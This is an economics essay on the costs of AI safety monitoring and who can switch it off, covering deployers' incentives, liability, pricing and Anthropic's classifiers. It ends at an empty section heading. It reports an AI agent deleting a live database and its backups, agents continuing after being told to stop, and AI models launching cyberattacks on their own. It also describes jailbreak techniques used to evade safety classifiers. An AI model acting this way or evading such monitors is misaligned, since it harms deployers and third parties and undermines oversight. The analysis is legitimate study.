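# Who pays for AI safety monitoring and how that shapes whether it stays on

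## What AI monitoring is, what it costs and who can turn it off

AI monitoring means using software or people to check what users ask an AI system, what it answers and what it does, so that someone can block harm, flag it or trace it afterwards. The companies that train models and the cloud firms that host them each do some of this checking. The businesses that deploy the models do the rest or leave it undone. Monitoring costs money and takes time, and much of the harm it prevents would fall on people who don't pay for it.

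Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) to place and change orders in a supplier's warehouse system. The supplier has given the agent a login. One wrong command could erase the supplier's order book and delay deliveries to dozens of shops that have no connection to the wholesaler. The wholesaler can run a second program that checks each of the agent's actions before it takes effect, but this program slows the agent, sometimes blocks a valid order and takes up some of an employee's time. The wholesaler has to decide whether to keep it running.

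The wholesaler is invented, but something similar happened in April 2026. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside the coding tool Cursor. The agent misread a routine task and deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups. The 30-hour outage hurt both PocketOS and its customers.

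In that story, Anthropic is the provider, the company that trains a model and offers it to others. PocketOS is the deployer, the business that uses the model in its operations. The user is whoever gives the instructions, often an employee of the deployer. A third party is anyone who suffers harm, is neither provider nor deployer, and has no contract covering the harm, like the shops waiting for their deliveries. Often a cloud reseller such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google sits between provider and deployer, offering the provider's model through its own cloud. The reseller can end up monitoring how the model is used. Microsoft, for example, hosts OpenAI's models in its own cloud and tells customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts or the answers, so Microsoft's software and employees have to check those customers for abuse.

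### Four kinds of checking

The simplest kind of monitoring runs a classifier, a model that scores text or actions as safe or harmful, on each request and each answer. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a typical design, in which classifiers sort text into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grade its severity as safe, low, medium or high. The filter can stop a plainly harmful answer before anyone reads it, without storing the prompt. But it works on only a small piece of text, and Microsoft notes that such classifiers often have no information about which tool an agent is about to run or what context it has built up. That makes them close to useless for the wholesaler, because a command that deletes ten thousand orders contains nothing hateful, sexual or violent.

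Some monitoring checks an AI agent's actions before they run. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now does this by default, using a classifier that judges each command and blocks those that look harmful. The classifier can stop a deletion, an agent that has drifted from its task, or an agent that is following a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an outsider has planted in material the agent reads. Anthropic reports that in internal evaluations the classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers did when they approved commands by hand, though it gives no figures.

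Neither of these will detect an attack whose every step looks ordinary. That requires keeping records and analysing them together across many sessions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns also show up only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds attackers who coordinate across accounts, and agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop. The drawbacks are that someone must store the prompts and that the analysis tends to be slow. An analyst may find a pattern days after a deletion that took nine seconds.

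People are the fourth kind of monitor. They can approve an action in advance or review what software has flagged, and they bring knowledge that no classifier has, such as which database is the live one or whether an odd request comes from a colleague doing legitimate research. But they get tired. Claude Code used to require the user's approval before every command or file change, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people kept clicking "approve" but stopped paying close attention to what they approved.

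The engineers Vorwerck interviewed at three client companies all leave routine work to the automatic check, but each takes back control at a particular point. Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro does so when the agent comments on other teams' code. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health will not let the check approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of the payroll firm Gusto verifies each step by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure, because "you're still responsible for what happens." All three step in where a mistake would have consequences for them. They are satisfied customers quoted in a vendor's own publication, so their accounts are weak evidence about deployers in general.

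### What monitoring costs, and whom

Computing is the obvious cost, since each automated check means running another model. When checks are included in a hosted service, the provider or reseller runs them and can recover the cost through its prices. Microsoft also sells content checking separately and charges the deployer by use. Classifiers have been getting cheaper to run, but several other costs are harder to reduce.

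Monitoring delays the deployer and its users, and human approval causes the most delay. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions now that a classifier has replaced the approval prompts. Automatic filters take time too. If Microsoft's filter is down or cannot finish soon enough, the request completes unfiltered. The response then carries an error message, which helps only if the deployer's software checks for it.

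When monitoring blocks or flags a harmless request or action, the false alarm also burdens the deployer and anyone waiting for the work. At Gusto, roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included at least one blocked action. Gusto takes this as a sign that the classifier is worth using, but the figure alone does not show how many of those blocks were mistakes.

Whoever employs the reviewers pays for their time, and the product's design can determine who that is. Microsoft's own employees review what its abuse monitoring flags. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement in which Anthropic's software sends flags to the customer, whose staff follow up on them. The cost of storage can also shift to the customer. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but a customer that keeps the records in its own cloud account pays the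 cloud company for storing, reading, writing and transferring them.

Keeping records also creates legal work. Large customers told Anthropic that if they let another company hold sensitive data, they have to notify all their own customers and update contracts. Some handle privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, which only certain people may read. Part of the burden falls on the clients and patients whose details are in the stored prompts, since they bear the risk of a leak.

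Delay, interruptions, false alarms and exposure of private data make up the friction of monitoring, meaning its burdens other than money. Firms can easily underestimate this friction because it is spread over many departments. *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* (Slater-Robins, 2026) lists approvals, testing, audit trails, human review and documentation among the less visible costs of business AI, though these are probably smaller than the costs of model usage and licences. David Menninger, an analyst at the research firm ISG, told Slater-Robins that in many enterprises the largest governance cost has come from adding controls to systems already built. If that is right, a deployer that starts without monitoring would pay more to add it later.

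### Who holds the switch

Customers can't turn off some checks. OpenAI scans images that customers send to its models for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review. It does this even for customers with zero data retention, which is a promise not to store prompts and responses after processing them. The law requires OpenAI to report any such material it finds.

Many more are on by default, but the deployer or even a single user can turn them off. Claude Code, for example, has a command-line option that lets any user disable every permission check. Anthropic named it "dangerously-skip-permissions" and calls it unsafe in most situations.

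Customers can turn off other checks only with the permission of the provider or reseller. OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic (requests that come from customers' own software) for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and customers need its approval to have the content of prompts and answers left out. In return, approved customers become responsible for making sure that their users follow OpenAI's policies. Anthropic has gone further with its most capable models and since June 2026 has required most business customers, including those who come through a reseller, to accept 30 days of data storage.

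A check can also be an optional extra, as with Microsoft's pay-as-you-go service, which is off until the deployer pays to turn it on. When a company downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, no provider or reseller is involved in running it, so the only monitoring is what the company installs. Hosted models can have gaps too. For example, Microsoft notes that content filtering is unavailable for certain types of model in its catalogue.

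The deployer is also rarely one person, so the engineer who finds a check annoying and the manager who would have to explain an accident may control different settings. According to Microsoft, employees using Copilot Chat can turn off harmful-content protection within a conversation only if their administrator has enabled the option. Administrators on Microsoft's developer platform can also set minimum safeguards for every model their company deploys there.

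### Permission in practice: Microsoft's rules

Microsoft's rules for the models it hosts cover several of these arrangements. The table combines Microsoft's published settings from December 2025 to June 2026.

| Control | Default | What any customer may do | What needs Microsoft's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Block medium and high severity | Block low severity as well, or block only high | Turning blocking off |
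| Shield against jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) | On | Turn it off | Nothing |
| Shield against instructions hidden in documents | Off | Turn it on | Nothing |
| Scanning of an agent's tool calls (in preview) | Runs only if the deployer's settings include it | Add it or leave it out | Nothing |
| Storage and human review of suspicious prompts | On | Nothing | Ending both |

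Under its June 2026 terms, Microsoft considers requests to turn off abuse monitoring only from customers and partners who are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme, and they must meet further requirements. Some advanced models may have stricter criteria. Most others cannot qualify, because Microsoft's *Configure content filters* stated in December 2025 that it was not possible to become a managed customer.

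*Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, shows how this can affect a small firm. Bell's startup handles sensitive material and had already set its filters to block only high-severity content. The filter still blocked a prompt in which the team could find no such content, and blocked it again after they cut everything that might be misread. Microsoft refused the startup's application for looser filters. The only reason it gave was "Unmanaged", and it added that it was accepting no applications for managed status. This is one customer's account, and Bell may be wrong about the prompt, but the stated reason concerned the startup's standing as a customer rather than the risk of its product.

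A customer approved for modified abuse monitoring may still be monitored automatically. Normally, Microsoft combines the classifiers' scores with patterns of use, such as repeated jailbreak attempts, and may select suspicious prompts for review. Another AI model reviews them first, and a Microsoft employee may step in if that review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain. After approval, Microsoft stops storing the customer's prompts for abuse monitoring and Microsoft employees stop reading them, but automated review may continue as each prompt arrives. If that review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access and may ask the customer to turn human review back on.

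Microsoft says that without human review, detection of abuse "may be less accurate", but it publishes no estimate of how much less. The loss probably falls mainly on cases that the software finds hard, since those are the main ones people review. Without stored prompts, Microsoft's investigators also have nothing to go back to if harm comes to light a month later, which Microsoft does not spell out. The customer can confirm that storage is off by checking a setting in its own Azure subscription, but the supplier in the opening example cannot see that setting and would not know that storage is off.

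The approval rules do little to protect that supplier, though. They make it hard to switch off filters for violent or hateful text, but the supplier needs the scan of tool calls, which could stop an agent from wiping out an order book. A deployer can omit that scan without asking anyone. Microsoft warns that an agent's settings override those of the underlying model, so a deployer that sets strict filters on the model but gives the agent looser ones, with no scan of its tool calls, ends up with the looser ones. These agent controls cover only agents built with Microsoft's own agent service. Microsoft also says that its safeguards do not replace each customer's responsibility to choose and configure controls, which leaves the decision with the wholesaler.

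### Externality, moral hazard and liability

In economics, an externality is a cost that a decision puts on people who have no part in making it. If the wholesaler turns off the check, it saves the whole cost of checking but takes on only part of the added risk. The shops take on another part without being asked. Monitoring can also create externalities, as it does for the patient whose records sit in a provider's logs, so more monitoring is not always better.

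Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. Insurance is the standard example. A wholesaler whose policy covers any damage its AI agent does has less reason to put up with a check that interrupts its staff. A deployer may also take less care if it expects the provider to catch every dangerous command or to pay for the ones it misses.

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, is the usual remedy for both, because it can shift the supplier's loss to whoever could have prevented it. Its two main forms are negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, the supplier must prove fault, for instance that a careful company would have left the check on. Under strict liability, it only has to show that the agent caused the damage. Either form deters the wholesaler less if it is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause.

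The contracts described above assign some of this responsibility between the firms that sign them. OpenAI's terms make approved customers answer for their users, and Microsoft's leave the choice of safeguards to the deployer. A shop that signed neither would ordinarily have to rely on general law, which is still unsettled. After two OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on their own, the AFP news agency report *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (Digital Journal, 2026) described responsibility for what AI does by itself as legally untested. The wholesaler knows fairly well what the check costs each month, but it can only guess whether it would ever have to pay for the supplier's lost orders or the shops' empty shelves.

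## Why a deployer may switch off monitoring that is worth its cost

A deployer that considers only its own finances will keep monitoring on if it costs no more than the losses it prevents for the firm. The size of those losses depends on how much monitoring lowers the chance of an incident and how much of the damage the deployer would have to pay for.

To put this as a rule, let *c* be what monitoring costs the deployer in a year, friction included. Let *p₀* be the yearly chance of an incident without monitoring and *p₁* the chance with it. An incident costs the deployer *L* and third parties *H*, and the deployer expects to pay a share *s* of that outside harm. It keeps monitoring on if

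*c* ≤ (*p₀* − *p₁*) × (*L* + *sH*)

Someone who weighted every victim's loss equally would use the same rule with *s* set to 1 and count the full cost of monitoring, whoever paid it.

The share *s* is the product of several guessed probabilities, such as the chance that victims find out whose agent did the damage and the chance that they then win in court. If both are one half, the deployer expects to pay for a quarter of the damage.

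### The wholesaler's sums

The wholesaler from the previous section can serve as an example, with invented figures. Checking its agent costs $20,000 a year, of which $12,000 is computing and $8,000 is friction. The check lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 0.5%. An incident would cost the wholesaler $400,000 and the supplier and the shops a combined $4 million.

The check therefore prevents $66,000 of expected harm a year (1.5% of $4.4 million) and costs $20,000 a year. But only $6,000 of that harm (1.5% of $400,000) would be the wholesaler's own loss. If the wholesaler never expects to pay for anyone else's losses, keeping the check on costs it a net $14,000 a year, so it turns the check off. It would keep the check on only if it expected to pay at least 23% or so of the harm to others, about $933,000 per incident.

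This conclusion holds under fairly large changes in the numbers. With the same losses, the check is worth its $20,000 cost to all parties combined if it lowers the yearly risk by about half a percentage point. For the wholesaler, which counts only its own loss, the check must lower the risk by five percentage points. If the reduction is between those two figures, the wholesaler will turn off a check that is worth its cost overall.

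Some checks fail both tests. If the outside harm were $500,000, the check would prevent only $13,500 of expected harm, and the wholesaler would be right to turn it off.

In the invented case, the wholesaler gets about 9% of the benefit of its own precaution, and there is a real example close to this. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) cites a study by Ayres and Levitt of LoJack, a hidden system for recovering stolen cars. Because thieves can't tell which cars have it, LoJack deters theft from every car in the area, and the owners who pay for it get less than 10% of the total benefit.

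The rule treats the wholesaler as indifferent to risk, but a small firm might gladly pay more than $6,000 to remove most of its chance of losing $400,000. The rule also assumes that the wholesaler knows the probabilities, which it almost certainly doesn't. A manager who has never seen an agent delete anything may put the risk near zero and turn the check off, even when the firm would have to pay for the whole loss. A manager who has just read about PocketOS may overestimate the risk and keep a check that isn't worth its cost.

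### An older problem in computer security

Security researchers noticed the same mismatch long before AI agents. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weakness does, and that systems are likely to fail when the party able to protect them doesn't suffer from the failure. He cited an example from the economist Hal Varian about attackers who, in early 2000, took over many people's computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Varian observed that a computer's owner might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect the machine, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon or Microsoft. In terms of the rule, the owners had an *L* worth protecting and an *s* of roughly zero.

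Five years later, Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) reviewed the research that had followed. Two of the ideas it describes apply to the wholesaler. One is hidden action, which arises when one party to a deal can affect the outcome in a way the other cannot observe. The supplier has this problem because it cannot see the wholesaler's settings.

The other is the "market for lemons", named after George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for good ones, so the good ones disappear from the market. Anderson and Moore apply this to software, where customers can't judge how secure a product is, so vendors earn little by making it more secure. The same probably applies to monitoring. A wholesaler that could prove it checks its agent might win better terms from the supplier, which would add to the $6,000, but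 without proof it gets the same terms as a wholesaler that doesn't check.

### Firms with too little to lose

If the law made the wholesaler pay for all the harm, and it had the money to do so, *s* would be 1 and its benefit from the check would rise to the full $66,000.

Suppose the wholesaler can lose at most $1 million before it is bankrupt. Without the check, it expects to lose 2% of that, or $20,000 a year. With the check, it expects to lose $5,000. The check saves it $15,000 but costs $20,000, so the wholesaler turns it off even though the law makes it liable for all the harm. Stricter law can't help, because the wholesaler has only $600,000 left after its own $400,000 loss and can't pay for more than 15% of the outside harm.

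*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard analysis. Shavell pointed out that a party with $30,000 in assets treats an accident with $100,000 in liability exactly as it would treat one with $30,000. In his model, where liability is strict and nobody has insurance, parties with very few assets take no care, and those with more take more care as their assets grow. Parties that can't cover their full liability also take up dangerous activities too readily, because they don't face the full cost of an accident. For AI, that second effect would mean small firms giving agents access that the agents shouldn't have at all.

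Shavell also found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, leaving the check on removes all of the wholesaler's liability to outsiders if that counts as careful enough, whereas under strict liability it only makes an incident less likely. With that liability removed, the wholesaler's expected loss falls from $20,000 to $2,000 (0.5% of its own $400,000). The $18,000 saving still isn't enough for a firm with $1 million at stake to keep the check on. But a firm with $1.1 million at stake would keep it on under negligence, while under strict liability a firm would need to have $1.33 million at stake.

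Insurance can strengthen or weaken the wholesaler's incentive to keep the check on. At a fair price, a policy covering the whole $4.4 million would cost $88,000 a year without the check and $22,000 with it. The wholesaler therefore saves $66,000 a year in premiums by leaving the check on, but only if the insurer can see whether it is on and charges accordingly. Otherwise the premium is the same either way. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reached the same conclusion about compulsory insurance, and warned that requiring it can also exclude some firms that have few assets but ought to be allowed to operate.

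The wholesaler is unlikely to buy such a policy by choice. It expects to lose $20,000 a year with no insurance and no check, but would pay $42,000 with both. The second figure is higher because most of the premium covers harm that the wholesaler could never have paid for.

One remedy in Shavell's 1986 paper is to extend liability to other parties that have their own assets and some control over what the injurer does. With AI, the provider is the obvious candidate. People disagree about how much a provider can control a deployer's agent, and much of the argument over who should pay depends on that question.

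### Records that count against the firm that keeps them

The wholesaler's monitoring often changes *s*, because it produces records that the victims' lawyers can request. So far we have assumed that *s* is the same with or without monitoring.

Suppose that without monitoring the wholesaler expects to pay 10% of the outside harm, since nobody could easily show what its agent did, and that the logs from monitoring would raise this share to 60%. Without monitoring, its expected loss is 2% of $800,000 (its own $400,000 plus 10% of $4 million), or $16,000 a year. With monitoring, it is 0.5% of $2.8 million ($400,000 plus 60% of $4 million), or $14,000. Monitoring cuts the chance of an incident from 2% to 0.5% but saves the wholesaler only $2,000 a year. If the share stayed at 10%, monitoring would save it $12,000, so the logs add $10,000 a year in expected liability. If the logs raised the share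 to 70%, the wholesaler would gain nothing from monitoring, even if it were free and caused no friction.

The effect is strongest for monitoring that works mainly by keeping records, such as the analysis of many sessions together. A check that blocks a dangerous command and stores nothing avoids it. Records can also clear a firm by showing that it acted carefully or that the fault lay elsewhere. If they lowered the wholesaler's share from 10% to nothing, its check would save it $14,000. The legal rule determines which effect is larger, and the wholesaler's lawyers may well advise it to assume that records would hurt it more than they help.

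Courts or lawmakers could remove this penalty on keeping records by shifting the burden of proof to firms without them. Anderson and Moore also consider the burden of proof important in explaining bank losses from cash-machine fraud. If a court presumed that an agent was at fault when its firm had no records, that firm would pay the same 60% as a firm with records. The check would then save the wholesaler $42,000 a year, so the wholesaler would keep it on.

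There are practical reasons to expect a low *s* when nobody has records. In Kunreuther and Heal's airline case, it may be impossible to tell after an explosion whether the bomb was in one of the airline's own bags or in one transferred from another carrier. As of 2002, they knew of no court that had held one party liable to another for failing to invest in protection. They also cite a New York ruling that someone who negligently sets fire to a building owes damages to its owner but not to the owners of other buildings the fire spreads to. The shops waiting for their deliveries might be in the same position as those other owners.

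### When others could do the checking

The wholesaler, the supplier and the provider could each prevent an incident, so each may hold back in the hope that another will act. The supplier could refuse to let any outside agent delete more than a few orders at a time, and the provider could screen commands before returning them.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes such cases. When the parties' efforts add up, like those of builders working on one city wall, the party with the most to gain per dollar of effort does all the work. There is always too little protection, because that party ignores what the others would lose. Another party may also be able to do the work for less. Suppose $2 million of the outside harm falls on the supplier, and the supplier can buy the same reduction in risk for $25,000. It gains $30,000 from the reduction, so it buys it, even though the wholesaler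 could have done the job for $20,000.

For this situation, Varian recommends fining whichever party can reduce the risk most cheaply, with the fine equal to everyone else's losses. With AI, it isn't obvious which party that is, because a provider can probably run a classifier more cheaply than its customers can, but a deployer knows its own systems better.

In other systems, protection is only as good as the least careful party's effort. If a supplier gives logins to ten wholesalers' agents, a prompt injection need only succeed against one of them. Varian shows that such systems become less reliable as more parties join. He also shows that strict liability generally fails to produce the right amount of effort, and recommends a negligence rule instead. His algebra implies that a party fully compensated for every failure has no reason to make any effort of its own. That is harmless if someone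 else's effort can take its place, but not when everyone's effort is necessary. A supplier that could always recover its losses from the wholesalers might never bother to limit what their agents can delete.

Kunreuther and Heal describe a different way one firm's decision affects another's. In their model, two airlines transfer bags to each other, and each decides whether to screen the bags it checks in. Screening costs 95. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own passengers' luggage. Neither airline screens the bags transferred to it, and if the other airline doesn't screen either, there is also a 20% chance that one of those bags will contain a bomb.

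If the other airline screens, screening saves an airline 100, which is more than the 95 it costs. If the other doesn't, screening saves only 80, because a transferred bomb would sometimes have destroyed the plane anyway. So either both airlines screen or neither does, and both outcomes are stable. Each airline would be much better off if both screened, because it would pay 95 instead of facing an expected loss of 280. A tax of just over 15 on an airline that doesn't screen, or a subsidy of the same size for one that does, would make screening worthwhile whatever the other airline did. An industry association could achieve the same thing without a tax or subsidy by requiring its members to screen and letting them refuse bags from airlines that don't.

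In their analysis, the problem is worse for computer networks than for airlines, because a bomb destroys one plane, but an intruder who gets into one machine may be able to reach all the others. As the number of unprotected machines grows, the benefit of protecting one more falls towards zero.

For AI deployers, this effect is probably smaller than the basic externality while serious incidents remain rare. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that some other firm's unchecked agent will wipe out the supplier's order book and cause the wholesaler the same $400,000 loss. The wholesaler's benefit from its own check would fall from $6,000 to $5,400, which would matter only to a firm that was already close to indifferent. The effect could matter much more if many firms' agents shared the same systems and passed instructions to one another, a situation closer to the network than to the airport.

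The two models also imply different responses to news that others are monitoring. When efforts add up, as in Varian's first case, the news is a reason to monitor less, so a provider that advertises its own screening might lead some deployers to drop theirs. In Kunreuther and Heal's model it is a reason to monitor more, so an association that persuades half its members to check their agents might lead the rest to do the same.

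### Free monitoring that still goes off

If the price of monitoring deters deployers, a provider can run the checks at its own expense, as Anthropic does by waiving the charge for the classifier in Claude Code. This would save the wholesaler the $12,000 of computing but leave the $8,000 of friction. The check is worth only $6,000 to the wholesaler, so it would still turn the check off. If the provider also cut the friction to $5,000, for instance by reducing false alarms, the wholesaler would leave the check on.

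If the provider recovers the $12,000 by charging more for the model, the wholesaler still pays for the check but can no longer save the money by switching it off. A deployer's decision depends on how much it would save by switching monitoring off, which can be very different from how much it pays for monitoring.

The table uses that basis to compare the common ways of charging. It assumes the wholesaler expects no liability, so the wholesaler keeps the check on only if switching it off would save $6,000 or less.

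| How the provider charges | Saved by switching off, with $8,000 of friction | Saved by switching off, with $5,000 of friction |
|---|---|---|
| Per call | $20,000: goes off | $17,000: goes off |
| Flat add-on, when it comes up for renewal | $20,000: goes off | $17,000: goes off |
| Flat add-on, already paid for the year | $8,000: goes off | $5,000: stays on |
| Premium tier that the firm wants anyway | $8,000: goes off | $5,000: stays on |
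| Bundled into the price of the model | $8,000: goes off | $5,000: stays on |
| Bundled, with a $3,000 rebate for keeping it on | $5,000: stays on | $2,000: stays on |

A firm that pays for monitoring per call can save money by switching it off at any moment, even for a single busy afternoon. With a flat add-on, the firm can save only by not renewing. A premium tier works like a bundle for a firm that would buy the tier for its other features. For a firm that wants only the monitoring, it works like an expensive add-on, and many such firms will never buy it.

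Vendors still have a commercial reason to like premium tiers. Anderson quotes the nineteenth-century French economist Jules Dupuit on why some railways gave third-class passengers open carriages with wooden benches. A roof would have cost little, but leaving it off scared passengers who could afford second class into buying second-class tickets. Anderson says software companies do much the same when they disable features in the cheap version. If monitoring is one of those features, the customers who pay least go without it. They are probably often small firms, which are also the most likely to be judgment-proof.

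### What guardrails cost at list price

Cloud companies sell automated checks of prompts and answers under the name of guardrails, and some of them publish their prices.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, resells models from many providers through a service called Bedrock. Under the *Amazon Bedrock* price list, as it stood in August 2026, customers pay for safety filters almost purely by the call. Filters for harmful content cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each, and a filter for topics the customer wants to avoid costs the same. A filter for personal and other sensitive information costs $0.10, and simple word filters are free. Every filter is optional, and AWS charges only for those a customer uses. AWS gives the example of a customer-support chatbot that answers 1,000 queries an hour with the content and topic filters on, for which filtering costs $0.90 an hour. That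 comes to about $7,900 a year if the chatbot runs day and night, and the customer could halve it by dropping either filter.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced cuts of 80% for content filters and 85% for topic filters. Reversing those cuts gives a cost of about $46,000 a year to run both filters on the same chatbot before December 2024.

Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, which screens prompts, answers and agents' interactions, is priced in several ways. In August 2026 the first 2 million tokens each month were free (a token is a fragment of text, often about four characters long), and each further million cost $0.10. At four characters to a token, checking the traffic of AWS's example chatbot would cost less than $400 a year, though the comparison is rough because the two companies' services don't check for quite the same things. Subscribers to the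 higher tiers of Google's security product get 3 billion tokens a month, and Model Armor also comes with the company's Gemini Enterprise app. Turning Model Armor off saves a pay-as-you-go customer a little money on each request, but saves nothing for a subscriber that stays within its allowance.

Microsoft charges per user for Agent 365, which companies use to observe, govern and secure their AI agents. The product became generally available in May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026), from Licensing School, which teaches Microsoft's licensing rules, lists it as an add-on at $15 per user per month. Microsoft also includes it in its Microsoft 365 E7 subscription, but not in E3 or E5. A firm with 100 users would pay $18,000 a year for the add-on, and ignoring its alerts would not reduce that fee.

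These prices suggest that computing is now a small part of the cost of monitoring, at least for text filters. The wholesaler's hypothetical $12,000 would pay for AWS's two filters on about 1,500 chatbot queries an hour all year, which is probably more than most small firms need. Checks on an agent's actions probably cost more, since the checking model may have to read a long history of the agent's work to judge a single command. Where computing is cheap, including it in the price does little to reduce the deployer's reason to switch monitoring off, and friction determines whether it stays on.

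The remaining design, the rebate, is the only one in the table that offsets friction as well as price. Neither AWS nor Google includes one in its guardrail prices. For a wholesaler with $8,000 of friction and free computing, a rebate of $2,000 a year would be enough to keep the check on. A $2,000 surcharge on customers that turn the check off would have the same effect, as a tax and a subsidy do in Kunreuther and Heal's model. The provider would then collect money instead of paying it out, but it might lose the customer to a rival with no surcharge. Under either arrangement, a deployer could leave the check on, set it as loosely as the provider allows and tell its staff to ignore the flags.

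## The case for leaving it to providers and their customers

In the wholesaler's calculation, the provider's terms are fixed and the two firms never negotiate. In practice they have a contract, and both stand to lose if the agent does damage. A model with a reputation for deleting databases will be harder to sell, and the published record of the PocketOS deletion names Anthropic's model and Cursor as well as PocketOS.

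On this view, governments can leave monitoring to a provider and its customer. Whichever firm can run a check more cheaply will agree to run it, and the price the customer pays will adjust. A provider that runs its own monitor pays for the computing and loses customers over false alarms, so it has good reason to reduce computing costs and false alarms. Lawmakers know less than either firm about what a check costs and which mistakes matter, and a badly targeted rule can make products less safe.

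### Contracts that reward leaving checks on

Providers already use contracts this way for copyright. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover business customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, unless the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant filters or safety features. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets a similar condition for customers who can configure their own safeguards. As with the rebate in the previous section, a deployer that switches off a filter loses something of value.

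A contract could do the same for the wholesaler. Suppose half of the $4 million in outside harm falls on the supplier, and the supplier issues logins only to firms that agree to pay for any damage to it. The check would then save the wholesaler $36,000 a year (1.5% of $2.4 million), so a wholesaler that could afford to pay for the damage would keep the $20,000 check on. The shops would get the same protection without signing a contract.

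Current terms for agents put most of the burden on the customer. OpenAI makes customers responsible for what agents do on their behalf and for oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) predicts that providers will resist making promises about agents, because the main risk is unwanted behaviour that nobody can foresee. But it makes little sense to leave customers with checks that the provider can run far more cheaply.

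### How Anthropic cut the cost of its own monitor

The best evidence that providers will make monitoring cheaper comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a version in which one language model read each prompt and another read the answer as it appeared. In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, up from 14% without the classifiers. But the classifiers increased computing by 23.7%, and refusals on Anthropic's ordinary chat traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

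A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a system that was cheaper to run and harder to beat. Attackers had learned to split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model answer in code. Anthropic first tried a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. It stopped more attacks but cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers.

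The saving came from running the compute-heavy classifier only when necessary. A probe now checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the total, to that classifier. The probe takes very little compute because it is a simple formula applied to numbers the model already produces as it writes. It can flag harmless exchanges without annoying anyone, because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal. Only about one in 110 flagged exchanges ended in a refusal.

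The table shows the four versions of the design in order. A serious jailbreak here is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions Anthropic gave its testers.

| Version | Extra computing (original = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One check that reads both together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
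| Small model first, larger one if flagged | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger model if flagged | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the last version would add roughly 1% to computing if it ran on the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, an older model. Google has been working on a similar approach. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computing quickly ruled out most of the candidates.

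The fall in refusals is less impressive than the fall in cost. Anthropic reports an 87% drop by comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured a system of the original design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the probe version refused slightly more than the version before it. The 0.05% also comes from a month-long trial in which the system scored real traffic in the background, so it doesn't measure how customers reacted.

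If a provider could cut the cost of checking agents' actions by the same proportion, the wholesaler's computing cost would fall from $12,000 to about $420. The wholesaler would still switch the check off, because the friction would remain.

Providers also have a commercial reason to reduce the friction their safeguards cause. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%. By August, a retrained classifier had cut these diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* then announced cybersecurity checks that would interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often per session, and presented the change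 as a response to customers' complaints.

This incentive is weaker when the customer pays for the mistake. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the company charges for a request if its biology check stops it before the model has written anything, but not if its cybersecurity check does. Anthropic says it charges in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does so only in the categories where false alarms are rarest, but a customer with an innocent biology question can still be charged for a refusal.

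### What competition does to safety spending

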